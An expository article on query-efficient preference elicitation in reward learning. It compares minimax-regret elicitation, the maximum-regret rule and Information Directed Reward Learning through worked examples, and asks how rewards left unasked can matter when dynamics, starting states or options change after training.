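# Preference questions aimed only at current decisions: query efficiency and robustness when conditions change

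## Why some preference questions do not affect an agent's decisions

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program estimates what a person wants from evidence about their preferences, then plans towards that goal. The person may demonstrate a task, score an outcome, or pick the better of two possible behaviours. The method suits tasks whose goal is hard to write as a formula.

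Human answers are slow and expensive to collect, so a program that chooses its own questions can save time and money by skipping any whose answer could not change what it does. Whether an answer could change anything depends on the program's surroundings. A question whose answer made no difference in training can determine the program's choice later, when a door closes or a new option appears.

### Rewards, policies and returns

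Researchers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and dynamics P that give the probability of each next state once the agent acts. It also has a distribution α over starting states, a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function r. The reward function represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each state, action or outcome. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state. In reward learning, the agent knows its environment, or can explore it with little effort, and lacks only r.

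Take a delivery robot that starts each run in a lobby, crosses one of four rooms and hands over a parcel, which ends the run. The person has views about where the robot should drive. The robot's learning program (the learner, for short) so far has only a range for each reward:

| Place | Lowest plausible reward | Highest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby | −1 | 1 |
| Hall | 2 | 4 |
| Courtyard | 3 | 5 |
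| Workshop | −3 | 1 |
| Boiler room | −2 | 1 |

A policy's visitation frequencies, f, record how often, discounted over time, it reaches each state or state-action pair. With γ = 0.9, the policy "go through the hall" has a frequency of 1 for the lobby, 0.9 for the hall one step later, and 0 for everything else. The policy's return, the total discounted reward it collects, multiplies each frequency by the matching reward and adds up the results:

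G(π) = f · r

For the hall route, this gives r(lobby) + 0.9 × r(hall). Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the calculation splits into two parts. The frequencies depend only on the policy and the environment, so the person's preferences enter only through r.

Regret is the return lost by following a given policy instead of the best one under the true reward. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, write it as the maximum of g · r − f · r over all achievable frequencies g. If the hall is really worth 3 and the courtyard 4, and every other room is worth much less, the regret of taking the hall is 0.9.

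### Questions, answers and the posterior

The learner works in a loop. It holds a probability distribution over reward functions, scores the possible questions with a formula (the acquisition rule), puts the top-scoring one to the person, and updates the distribution in the light of the answer. The updated distribution is the posterior. If D stands for the answers so far, q for the new question and y for its answer, Bayes' rule gives

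P(r | D, q, y) ∝ P(y | q, r) × P(r | D)

The factor P(y | q, r) is a model of how people answer. For pairwise comparisons, where the person sees two trajectories A and B and picks the better, a common choice is the Boltzmann model, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state in this form:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β G(A)) / [exp(β G(A)) + exp(β G(B))]

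The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better route. If the two routes have equal returns, the person is equally likely to pick either, and if the returns differ widely, a mistake is unlikely. Suppose the learner considers two reward functions equally likely. In the first, the courtyard is worth 4 and the hall 3, and in the second, these values are swapped. The two routes then differ in return by 0.9, and with β = 1 the person picks the better one 71% of the time. One answer in favour of the courtyard raises the learner's confidence in the first reward function from 50% to 71%, and a second raises it to 86%.

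### Cancelled and dominated rewards

To choose between two policies, the learner needs only the difference in their returns, (f₁ − f₂) · r. In this difference, each state's unknown reward is multiplied by the gap between the two policies' visits to that state. The robot crosses the lobby exactly once on every route, so the gap is zero and the lobby's reward, however large, doesn't affect the choice of room. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* with a robot choosing among four foods, one of which every sensible route collects.

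The workshop's reward does not cancel, because some policies enter the workshop and others avoid it. But that reward is at most 1, and the hall is worth at least 2, so no plausible value makes the workshop route the best one. The same is true of the boiler room. These rewards are dominated, so learning their exact values would not change the agent's decision. Regan and Boutilier observe that bounds on rewards, combined with the dynamics, can rule out whole regions of the state space in this way.

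Dominance depends on the rest of the posterior as well as on the environment, so it can appear as answers come in. For example, if an answer established that the courtyard's value is above 4, the hall would be dominated too, and the learner could stop. Cancellation depends only on frequencies, so answers cannot create or remove it among a fixed set of policies.

Acquisition rules differ in whether they take any of this into account. A reward-targeted rule tries to reduce uncertainty about the reward function itself. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe the standard version, which in the present notation is

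q* = argmax I(y ; r | q, D)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which learning the answer should shrink uncertainty about the other quantity. A policy-targeted rule tries only to find a good policy. Lindner and colleagues take two plausibly optimal policies whose difference in return is most uncertain, and choose

q* = argmax I(y ; G(π₁) − G(π₂) | q, D)

Suppose the learner can ask for a noisy rating of any one place, and every value in each range is equally likely. Under the reward-targeted rule, the learner asks about the workshop first because its range is the widest, although the robot will never drive there. The policy-targeted rule scores the lobby, workshop and boiler room at zero, so the learner asks about the hall or the courtyard instead. Those zeros assume that the learner treats the rewards as independent. If it believed that people who like the robot in the lobby tend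 to like it in the hall, a question about the lobby would give it some information about the hall.

### Reward functions that share an optimal policy

Skipping questions leaves the learner with many reward functions that fit the answers and recommend the same behaviour. Some of these would go on agreeing wherever the agent went. The best-known case is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced as a safe way to give a learning agent extra guidance. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

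R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory the additions cancel in pairs. What the agent gains on entering a state it pays back on leaving, and over an endless run with bounded Φ only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy loses that same amount, so their order stays as it was. (For runs that end, a standard condition, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates, is that Φ equals zero in terminal states.)

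Bonuses chosen less carefully can change the best policy. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle-riding agent that receives 3 extra points for each move in the right direction and nothing for moving back. The agent earns more by circling forever than by arriving. Subtracting 3 points for each backward move removes the incentive to circle.

Potential shaping changes the return from a given starting state by the same amount whatever the agent does. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that it therefore preserves optimal policies under any dynamics and any starting distribution. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also preserves them. Skalse and Abate proved that these two changes, alone or together, are the only ones that preserve a person's preferences over every possible lottery of trajectories from a given start. A learner can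 leave such differences unresolved without making worse decisions.

Shaping leaves the agent's decisions unchanged under new dynamics only if two conditions hold. The discount factor must stay the same, because the shaping terms cancel only at the γ used to compute them. The shaped reward must also keep depending on the state the agent actually reaches. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) describes how this second condition fails when a learner folds the shaping term into a reward for state-action pairs, using the training dynamics to fill in the next state. Under new dynamics, the same action leads to a different state, so the terms no longer cancel.

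The lobby's reward has no repayment built in. It cancels only because no route avoids the lobby.

Dominated rewards belong to a much larger family. Skalse and colleagues proved that a second reward function R₂ has the same set of optimal policies as R₁ exactly when some function Ψ over states satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. Ψ plays the part of a new value function. The optimal actions must tie at the top, and every other action may fall short by any amount at all. This is the freedom a learner uses when it declines to ask how bad the workshop is. But the average E runs over next states drawn from P, so the guarantee holds for that P and can lapse under another.

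Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions can be equivalent under current conditions but favour opposite actions when conditions change. In their example, an agent on a slippery grid that tries to step right lands straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 3 for landing straight right and 0 for either diagonal, while the other gives −1 for straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Both reverse the signs for the corresponding moves to the left. Trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both functions, and every behaviour on the slippery grid has the same expected reward under both. On firm ground, the first function favours going right and the second favours going left.

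*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by the same authors, assumed that nearly identical dynamics lead to nearly identical preferences over policies. The 2024 results show instead that if a learning method cannot distinguish rewards with the same average under the training dynamics, even a small change in dynamics can put the learned and true reward functions at the maximum possible distance from each other. This is a worst case over all reward functions, and a learner with good prior knowledge may do far better. The strong form of the result also requires rewards that depend on where the agent lands, as in the grid. In the robot's building, the rewards are simply for being in a place, and the problem comes from the ordinary kind of question that the learner skipped.

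### Four kinds of deployment shift

A deployment shift is a change after training in dynamics, starting states, available options or the mix of situations, while the person's true reward stays the same. The agent optimises its first policy, and the learner chooses its questions, for the training environment. With r fixed, a shift can alter the best policy only by altering which visitation frequencies the agent can achieve or how they combine. Regan and Boutilier define the achievable set by a linear constraint, a balance of visits that in its usual form reads

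f(s) = α(s) + γ Σ f(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

f(s) is the total frequency of s over all actions, and the sum runs over every state and action that could lead to s. The starting states determine α, the dynamics determine P, and the available options determine which actions the sum includes.

Suppose the learner has established during training that the courtyard is worth 5 and the hall 2, so the robot goes to the courtyard. Then the courtyard door develops a fault that diverts the robot into the workshop half the time. This change in dynamics lowers the highest achievable frequency for the courtyard from 0.9 to 0.45, with the workshop also at 0.45. Trying for the courtyard is now better than going to the hall only if the workshop is worth more than −1, and the learner never asked about the workshop's value.

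A new starting state changes α. Suppose the robot starts at a side entrance and can either go straight into the hall or go through the lobby to the courtyard. Only the second route visits the lobby, so the lobby's reward no longer cancels. With the hall worth 3 and the courtyard 4, the lobby route is better if the lobby is worth more than −0.6. The learner knows only that the lobby is worth between −1 and 1, so it cannot tell which route is better. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats transfer to new starting states as trivial, which is correct for reward functions that share their optimal policies at every state. A learner that compares returns only from the training start has not established that this condition holds. Skalse and colleagues found that the trajectories of an optimal policy leave the reward almost unconstrained in states the policy never visits.

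Changing the available options adds frequency vectors to the achievable set or removes them. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) gives the example of a robot that learns to bake in one kitchen. Two reward functions that produce the same cake there may produce different results in a second kitchen that offers something new. Removing options can do as much harm. If the hall and courtyard both close, the robot has to choose between the workshop and the boiler room, but the learner ruled out both without finding out which was worse.

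The mix of situations also affects which questions a learner asks. Suppose those two rooms are closed on one training run in a hundred. The overall frequencies are then a weighted average, 0.99 of the open-building vector plus 0.01 of the closed-building one. Wrongly choosing the boiler room reduces reward by at most 2.7 per closed run, or 0.027 averaged over all runs, so a learner that stops once worst-case regret falls below 0.05 will not ask the question. If closures rise to half of all runs, the same missing knowledge can reduce average reward by 1.35. The shift increases the possible regret from not knowing the reward function, even though a robot that knew it and could see which doors were shut would not need a different policy for the new mix.

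Choosing questions to learn the reward does not automatically solve this problem. Skalse and colleagues proved that even unlimited Boltzmann comparisons between complete trajectories that are all possible in one environment reveal nothing about the reward for moves the agent cannot reach there. Ellis and colleagues add that a rule that weighs every reward parameter equally ignores where the system will later operate, so it can ask about parameters that matter little there.

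Each rule needs a target set, which consists of the policies and environments for which the learner's questions are meant to settle the best choice. If the target set covers only runs that start in the lobby of a working building, the robot's learner only has to compare the hall with the courtyard. If it also covers the faulty door, the side entrance and the closures, all five places can matter. A wider target set requires more answers, and some of them will concern events that never happen. This leaves open which environments a learner should consider when choosing its questions.

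## Minimax-regret elicitation: an optimal policy with most rewards left unasked

Regan and Boutilier's method, first presented in 2009, accounts for only the environment the agent is in. The learner stops asking questions as soon as it can prove that its policy is good enough there, even if most of the reward function is still largely unknown.

### Reward intervals and worst-case regret

The learner starts with a lower and an upper bound on each reward r(s, a), like the ranges in the delivery robot's table. These bounds define a set R of reward functions that the person might have. The learner assigns no probabilities to the functions in R and judges each policy by its worst case over them.

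The definition has three stages. The first is the regret defined earlier, written here as Regret(f, r) for a policy with frequencies f under a known reward function r. The rival frequencies g come from F, the set that the agent can achieve. Since the learner does not know r, the second stage takes the worst case over R, which gives the policy's maximum regret:

MR(f, R) = max over r in R of Regret(f, r)

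The third stage finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret:

MMR(R) = min over f in F of MR(f, R)

Regan and Boutilier's 2011 follow-up, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, describes minimax regret as a game. A decision maker picks a policy f, and an adversary then picks the reward function r and rival policy g that maximize f's regret.

In the robot's building the hall is worth between 2 and 4 and the courtyard between 3 and 5. If the robot takes the hall, the adversary sets the hall at 2 and the courtyard at 5, and the loss is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If the robot takes the courtyard, the adversary can do no better than a hall at 4 and a courtyard at 3, for a loss of 0.9. Among fixed routes, then, the courtyard has the smallest maximum regret. (A robot that chose at random, taking the courtyard three times in four and the hall otherwise, would bring the figure down to 0.675.)

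When maximum regret reaches zero, the policy is optimal for every reward function left in R. This includes the person's own function, so the learner does not need to identify it. If the person accepts a small loss, the learner can stop asking questions earlier.

The calculation is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. The procedure in the 2011 paper finds the best f against a short list of adversary replies, adds the most damaging reply not yet on the list, and repeats until no new reply does more damage. The learner has to redo this calculation after each answer, and it uses both f and the adversary's policy g to help choose the next question.

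### Bound queries and two ways to choose them

Regan and Boutilier's learner uses bound queries of the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?" A yes raises the lower bound on r(s, a) to b, and a no lowers the upper bound to b. The learner sets b at the midpoint of the two bounds, so either answer halves the gap between them, Δ(s, a).

Under the halve-largest-gap strategy, the learner asks about the reward it knows least about:

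(s*, a*) = argmax Δ(s, a)

This is a reward-targeted rule in a very plain form. The current-solution strategy weights each gap by visitation frequency, using the minimax policy f and the adversary's policy g:

(s*, a*) = argmax max{ f(s, a) Δ(s, a), g(s, a) Δ(s, a) }

A reward that neither policy reaches scores zero, however wide its interval.

The delivery robot's learner asks about different rooms under the two strategies. Under halve-largest-gap, it asks first about the workshop, which has a gap of 4, and then about the boiler room, which has a gap of 3. Neither answer changes the maximum regret of 0.9. Under current-solution, both of these rooms score zero, while the hall and the courtyard each score 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

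The lobby, however, scores 1 × 2 = 2, so the learner asks about it first, even though its reward cancels out of every comparison between routes. This happens because the formula uses the larger of the two visitation frequencies instead of their difference, so it screens out places that neither policy visits but not places that both visit equally. Here the flaw adds one unnecessary question. The lobby's gap then falls to 1, and the learner asks about the hall or the courtyard next. Suppose it asks whether the hall is worth at least 3. If the answer is no, the courtyard cannot be worse than the hall, so regret is zero and the learner can stop after two questions. If the answer is yes, the maximum regret stays at 0.9 and the learner must continue.

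### How much the learner left unasked

Regan and Boutilier tested the strategies on 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards each. A program that knew the true rewards answered the questions. With current-solution questions, maximum regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward.

By then the learner still knew little about the reward function as a whole. The total length of the intervals had fallen only to 67.8% of its starting value, compared with 15.6% under halve-largest-gap. Each question about a reward at least halves its interval, so one question about every reward would have left no more than 50%. The learner therefore had a provably optimal policy even though it had never asked about rewards accounting for at least 35.6% of the original uncertainty.

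The saving was larger in a more structured problem, in which the agent allocates computing resources. The learner asked about an average of 106.5 of the 900 state-action pairs, or 12%, and needed only its initial bounds on the rewards for the rest.

The 2011 paper also reports that minimax regret is much more effective for elicitation than maximin, which selects the policy with the best worst-case return. Maximin leads to conservative policies because it guards against low rewards even where every alternative would do just as badly.

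The proof of optimality holds only if the answers are correct. A wrong yes or no can remove the person's true reward function from R, and the learner would then be certain of something false. The simulated answers contained no mistakes, so the figures show how few questions a perfectly consistent person would face. With real people, a learner would probably have to ask some questions twice.

### When the achievable policies change

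The agent's policy f and the adversary's policy g both come from F, the set of policies achievable in one environment. The 2011 paper defines F for a fixed MDP, using the balance of visits set out earlier. A maximum regret of zero therefore proves that no policy achievable in this environment can beat f. If a deployment shift changes F, the proof does not cover policies that have become possible.

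Regan and Boutilier measured regret only in the environment for which the learner had chosen its questions, so their results neither confirm nor rule out a loss under deployment shift.

An invented example shows how large the loss could be. An agent must choose one option and may not randomise. Option A is worth between 6 and 7, and option B between 2 and 5. Option C is worth anything from 0 to 10, but it is unavailable, so the learner has never asked about it. A's lowest possible value exceeds B's highest, so A is the best available option, with a regret of 0, and the learner stops asking questions.

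Then C becomes available. In the worst case C is worth 10 and A is worth 6, so A's maximum regret jumps from 0 to 4. The person's preferences have not changed, and no earlier answer was wrong. One bound query, "Is C worth at least 5?", has these effects:

| State of knowledge | A's maximum regret | C's maximum regret | Minimax choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question: C in [0, 10] | 4 | 7 | A |
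| Answer no: C in [0, 5] | 0 | 7 | A |
| Answer yes: C in [5, 10] | 4 | 2 | C |

If the person answers no, A is again provably best. If they answer yes, A's maximum regret stays the same, but C now has a lower one, since at worst C is worth 5 and A is worth 7. The agent should switch to C, which lowers its maximum regret to 2. Asking at 6.5 instead of the midpoint would be better, because it would leave a maximum regret of 0.5 whatever the answer.

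During training, the current-solution strategy would have given C a score of zero because no available policy could reach it. Under halve-largest-gap, the first question would have been "Is C worth at least 5?" because C has the widest interval. The answer would be useful only if C later became available.

The lapse is less serious than the jump from 0 to 4 suggests, for two reasons. First, 4 is a worst case. If every value in the intervals were equally likely, C would be better than A only 35% of the time, and an agent that stuck with A would lose about 0.6 on average. Second, the intervals remain true after the shift, so a learner that has the new F can recompute minimax regret, detect that the guarantee no longer holds, and start asking questions again. The main danger is that an agent keeps acting on the old proof, or encounters the new option when nobody is there to answer.

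In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) wanted to learn how people weigh the goals of a heart-allocation system, such as survival after transplant and deaths on the waiting list. The outcomes such a system can achieve change with the patient population, the supply of donors and clinical practice. One reason they gave for not using minimax regret in its usual form is that a regret bound for one set of achievable outcomes does not generally carry over to another. An accurate estimate of the weights does carry over, so they asked people to compare hypothetical outcomes, which did not have to be achievable under any current policy.

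They also showed that minimax regret can do this job if the set of outcomes is wide enough. Let u be the person's true weights and û the estimate, both scaled to length 1, and let the outcomes include every non-negative vector of length 1. The best outcome for the person is then u itself, with a value of 1, and the regret of choosing û is

1 − û · u = ½ ‖û − u‖²

The right-hand side is half the squared error in the weights. On this widest set, low regret therefore requires an accurate estimate of the weights, and policy-targeted and reward-targeted rules no longer differ. Zilberstein and colleagues needed roughly 40 comparisons per participant, which is feasible when there is one weight for each goal of the whole system. Eliciting a separate reward for each of 900 state-action pairs would be much harder.

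A middle course is to take the worst case over a list of environments that the agent might plausibly face. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) defines regret this way for planning, and a later section covers how to choose questions under the same definition.

### The maximum-regret rule for robots

Few people could say whether a particular state and action is worth at least 5. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, kept the idea of worst-case regret but replaced bound queries with a choice between two complete paths. Each path P has a list of features, φ(P), such as its length or its distance from another car. The person's preferences are a list of weights w, and the cost of the path is φ(P) · w. Regret here is a ratio instead of a difference. If P is the best path under weights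 w_P and Q the best under w_Q, the regret of P under w_Q is

ρ(P, w_Q) = cost of P under w_Q / cost of Q under w_Q

If P would cost 12 under weights for which the best path costs 8, the ratio is 1.5. The learner holds a posterior over weights, and shows the person the two paths that maximise

p(w_P | D) × p(w_Q | D) × [ρ(P, w_Q) + ρ(Q, w_P)]

where D is the answers so far. The bracket is large when each path would be a bad mistake for a person who wanted the other. The two probabilities stop the learner from spending questions on weights that earlier answers have made implausible. Because the learner allows for mistaken answers, it never obtains a proof of zero regret. It also needs a planner that can find the best path for any weights, which Ellis and colleagues count as a practical drawback.

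Wilde and colleagues compared the maximum-regret rule with a reward-targeted rule, which selects questions to learn the weights. Simulated people, who sometimes made mistakes, answered ten questions in each of 200 runs. In a driving task with four features, the two rules did about equally well, although the reward-targeted rule gave more accurate weights. In a version with more features, the maximum-regret rule's median path error (the extra cost relative to the best path) was close to zero after eight questions, while the reward-targeted rule's was still about 0.05 after ten.

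The gap was widest in a third task, where a mobile robot crossed a map with 18 areas that the person might want it to use or avoid. The maximum-regret learner found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions, while the reward-targeted learner's average error was still about 0.15 after eight. The two learners' estimates of the weights were equally poor. As in Regan and Boutilier's problems, the agent could behave optimally while most of the reward function remained unknown.

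Later experiments gave the rule more mixed support. Lindner and colleagues got worse results from it than its inventors had, and thought differences in implementation probably explained this. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), maximum-regret questions produced less accurate weights than information-gain questions in a driving simulation, but both led to the best behaviour in the training scenario.

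The 2020 paper also included a test in new scenarios, but it didn't compare the two ways of choosing questions. Wilde and colleagues generated 200 estimates for each of 40 sets of true weights without running either learner. They then moved the other car to five new starting positions and checked which training measure better predicted path error there. Path error in the new scenarios had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in training and 0.28 with error in the weights. With more features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. For this kind of shift, an estimate that produced good driving in training usually also did so in the new scenarios.

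On the map, where the maximum-regret rule had its clearest advantage, neither measure of success in training predicted how the robot would do with a new start and goal. Wilde and colleagues attribute this to the features. Distance from another car matters in every driving scenario, so what a learner finds out about it in one scenario is useful in the next. But a weight for one area of a map matters only on trips that might pass through that area, just as the delivery robot's workshop matters only when the robot might end up there.

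Even the driving result depended on the scenarios. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, repeated the comparison with randomly generated situations and preferences. In the driving task, the correlation between reward in training and reward in a new situation averaged 0.48 and ranged from −0.57 to 0.90 across individual cases. The average was higher, at 0.80, in a task where a robot arm served drinks.

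They also give a simple case in which a shift changes which of two estimates performs better. A person cares equally about the length of a path and its smoothness, so the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5. One estimate has weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the other 0.6 and 0.4. In the first task, the first estimate loses 0.08 of reward and the second loses 0.52. When the goal moves, the first loses 0.17 and the second loses nothing. A learner that chose between them by regret in the first task would have kept the first estimate, which does worse after the goal moves.

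Wilde and Alonso-Mora proved that this effect has no general limit. However close to optimal an imperfect estimate is in training, there can be a new situation in which acting on it yields almost none of the achievable reward. They suggest searching for the test situations in which an estimate does worst, since testing on random ones cannot bound the loss.

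## Information Directed Reward Learning: two questions instead of four

Under Regan and Boutilier's current-solution strategy, the delivery robot's learner wasted a question on the lobby, which every route crosses. Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), which Lindner and colleagues published in 2021, avoids this by using the policy-targeted rule described earlier, under which the lobby's reward cancels out when routes are compared. IDRL also works with probabilities instead of worst cases, so it can handle noisy answers. The learner can ask for ratings of single states or whole trajectories as well as comparisons.

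### How the learner picks a question

The learner starts with a probability distribution over reward functions. It draws one function at random and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that does well under it. It repeats this, usually five times, to get a set of candidate policies. This procedure, known as Thompson sampling, produces each policy with about the same probability that the learner assigns to that policy being the best. A policy that isn't the best under any plausible reward function therefore almost never becomes a candidate.

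Next, the learner looks for the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain:

π₁, π₂ = argmax H(G(π) − G(π′) | D)

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Two policies can each have a very uncertain return and still score low here, if their returns rise and fall together. For that pair, it applies the policy-targeted rule:

q* = argmax I(y ; G(π₁) − G(π₂) | q, D)

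After each answer, the learner updates its distribution and normally draws new candidates. When the questions run out, the learner averages the remaining reward functions and trains its final policy on the average.

A more direct rule would be to choose questions by how much they reveal about which policy is best. Lindner and colleagues rejected it for two reasons. The learner would have to keep a probability for every possible policy, which is infeasible in all but tiny problems. It would also use questions to distinguish policies with almost equal returns, where choosing the wrong one would barely reduce the return.

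Both formulas become simpler if the learner models the rewards as a Gaussian process. In this model the rewards of any group of states have a joint normal distribution, and a function called a kernel sets how closely the rewards of two states go together. Let Σ be the matrix of variances and covariances of the rewards, and let v = f₁ − f₂ be the difference between the two policies' visitation frequencies. The difference in return is then normally distributed, with variance

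Var[G(π₁) − G(π₂)] = vᵀ Σ v

The entropy of a normal distribution rises with its variance, so the learner picks the pair with the largest variance and then the question that will leave the smallest. Suppose that the answer to a question is a weighted sum of rewards, cᵀr, plus noise with variance σ². The variance that remains after the answer is

vᵀ Σ v − (vᵀ Σ c)² / (cᵀ Σ c + σ²)

This depends on the question but not on what the person replies, so the learner can work it out before asking. For a rating of one state, c has a single 1. For a rating of a trajectory it has a 1 for each state along the way, and for a comparison of two states it has a 1 and a −1. (People usually say only which option they prefer, without saying by how much. Lindner and colleagues treat such an answer as a noisy measurement of the difference.)

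In the same model, the reward-targeted rule reduces to asking the question whose answer is most uncertain.

### The four foods

Lindner and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that collects food for a person in a small grid with walls. The robot has only four moves, and more food is always better. It doesn't know which foods the person likes, but it can ask for ratings of a cherry, an apple, some corn and a pear. Only two policies are plausibly optimal. One collects the cherry and the apple, the other collects the cherry and the corn, and neither collects the pear. As Lindner and colleagues show, the cherry cancels:

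G(π₁) − G(π₂) = [r(cherry) + r(apple)] − [r(cherry) + r(corn)] = r(apple) − r(corn)

A learner with a reward-targeted rule would ask about all four foods equally often. A learner using IDRL asks about the apple and the corn, and two questions are enough.

The variance formula gives the same result. Suppose the learner's beliefs about the four foods are independent, each with variance 1, and the ratings are exact. The variance of the difference between the two policies starts at 2. Rating the apple reduces it to 1, and then rating the corn reduces it to 0. Rating the cherry or the pear would not change it.

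The number of questions needed also depends on their form. If the robot could ask whether the person prefers apple or corn, one truthful answer would be enough for it to choose, even though it still would not know what any of the four foods is worth.

The learner's beliefs about the foods are independent, so the two ratings do not change what it believes about the cherry or the pear.

### What the skipped answers are worth if a wall opens

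We can extend the example to calculate the value of the missing answers, though this illustration does not come from the paper. Suppose that a wall opens after training, and the two best routes now differ only in that one collects the cherry and the other the pear. The learner's beliefs about the values of these two foods are independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. Zero is the value of an average food, so a negative value means only that a food is worse than average.

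With no further answers, the robot has to guess, and the food it picks is worth 0 on average. If it knew both values, it would take the better food, which is worth

E[max(r(cherry), r(pear))] = 1/√π ≈ 0.56

The expected loss from not knowing is therefore about 0.56. One exact answer removes most of it. If the learner knows the cherry's value, the robot takes the cherry when that value is above 0 and otherwise takes the pear, which gives

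E[max(r(cherry), 0)] = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40

An exact answer about the pear recovers the remaining 0.17.

Whether to ask in advance depends on the probability p that the wall will open and on the penalty c for each question, measured in the same units as the reward. The first question is worth asking if c < 0.40p, and a second is worth adding if c < 0.17p. With a penalty of 0.02 per question, the first is worth asking if the wall has more than a 5% chance of opening, and the second if the chance is above 12%. Asking only which of the two foods the person prefers would recover the whole 0.56, so at the same penalty that question would be worth asking if the chance is above 3.5%.

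The learner can also wait for the first answer before choosing the second question. If the cherry turns out to be exactly average, a rating of the pear is worth 0.40p. If the cherry is one standard deviation better or worse than average, the robot already has a good idea of what to do, so the pear rating is worth only 0.08p.

These figures are for a single trip. If the wall stays open and the robot makes n trips before anyone corrects it, the loss is n times as large. Over 100 trips, even a question that reduces reward by a full unit is worth asking if the wall has more than about a 2.5% chance of opening.

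The learner can also ask later, at a cost of c′, if the robot detects that the wall has opened and somebody is there to answer. Asking early saves that later cost only if the wall opens, so it is worthwhile only if c < p × c′ also holds. When early and late questions cost the same, this condition fails for any p below 1, and the learner should wait. Asking early therefore makes sense mainly when a later question would cost much more or could not be asked at all.

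### Regret, accuracy and computing time

Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL with simulated answers generated from a known reward function. The simplest tests used grids of 100 cells with random walls and 20 objects, two each of ten types. With IDRL, the learner found better policies from fewer questions than with the rival rules, but its estimate of the reward, averaged over the whole grid, was usually less accurate.

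The robot started each run in the same cell, so a question about an object it could not reach from there was useless. The kernel gave both objects of a type the same reward, so if a wall later opens and exposes a second copy of an object the person has already rated, the learner already has its value. If the new object is of a type the person never rated, the learner has no rating from which to estimate its reward.

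The clearest gains came in a corridor of 13 cells, where a simulated robot had to move forward and stop at a goal. The learner asked for ratings of short clips of the robot's behaviour. In one version the robot was a swimmer with a jointed body, and in the other it was a four-legged "ant". The table shows the regret after 20 ratings:

| How the learner chose its questions | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
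| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement on the best reward found so far | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, new candidate policies 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, new candidate policies 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, new candidate policies once | 7.6 | 12 |

IDRL cut regret by 82% for the swimmer and 87% for the ant, compared with a learner that chose questions to gain the most information about the reward. That learner did slightly worse than one that chose questions at random.

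The reward function in the corridor had 39 unknown weights, three for each cell. Twenty ratings can't determine 39 weights, whichever rule selects the questions, so every learner in the table finished with much of the reward function unknown. The IDRL learner asked for ratings where they affected the robot's next steps. It began with clips near the start and moved on to other parts of the corridor as the policy improved. The other learners spread their questions over the whole corridor. IDRL's final weights were not necessarily closer to the true ones overall than the other learners' weights.

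The robot always started in the leftmost cell, and the goal did not move. To know that it should turn back, a robot that started beyond the goal would need the weights for cells that the IDRL learner had less reason to ask about. Lindner and colleagues did not test other starts or goals there.

IDRL asked fewer questions but needed more computing time, because the learner has to train a new set of policies whenever it refreshes its candidates. A corridor run took about 40 hours with IDRL and two to three hours with the other rules. Choosing the candidates only once reduced the run time to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant. It also removed much of the improvement, although regret stayed lower than with the other rules.

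In a driving simulator, IDRL did only slightly better than choosing queries by information gain about the reward. The reward function had four features and a constant, so most of what a learner could find out about the reward probably also helped it choose a policy.

The last experiment replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network and used eight standard simulated movement tasks. Each learner received 1,400 comparisons of short clips. Averaged over the tasks, the IDRL learner reached good policies faster than learners that chose questions at random or by information gain about the reward. Results on individual tasks were mixed. IDRL was clearly ahead on a one-legged hopping task and about level on a two-legged walking task. On HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot runs forward, it did worse than the learner that asked random questions, even though this was the only task on which Lindner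 and colleagues had tuned the settings.

The researchers suspected that much of the variation came from the clips available to ask about. IDRL could use clips from its candidate policies as well as from its current best policy, which usually helped but sometimes hurt. With only five runs per task, it is hard to separate that effect from chance. An IDRL run took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, four times as long as a run with the other rules.

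### Learning for more than one environment

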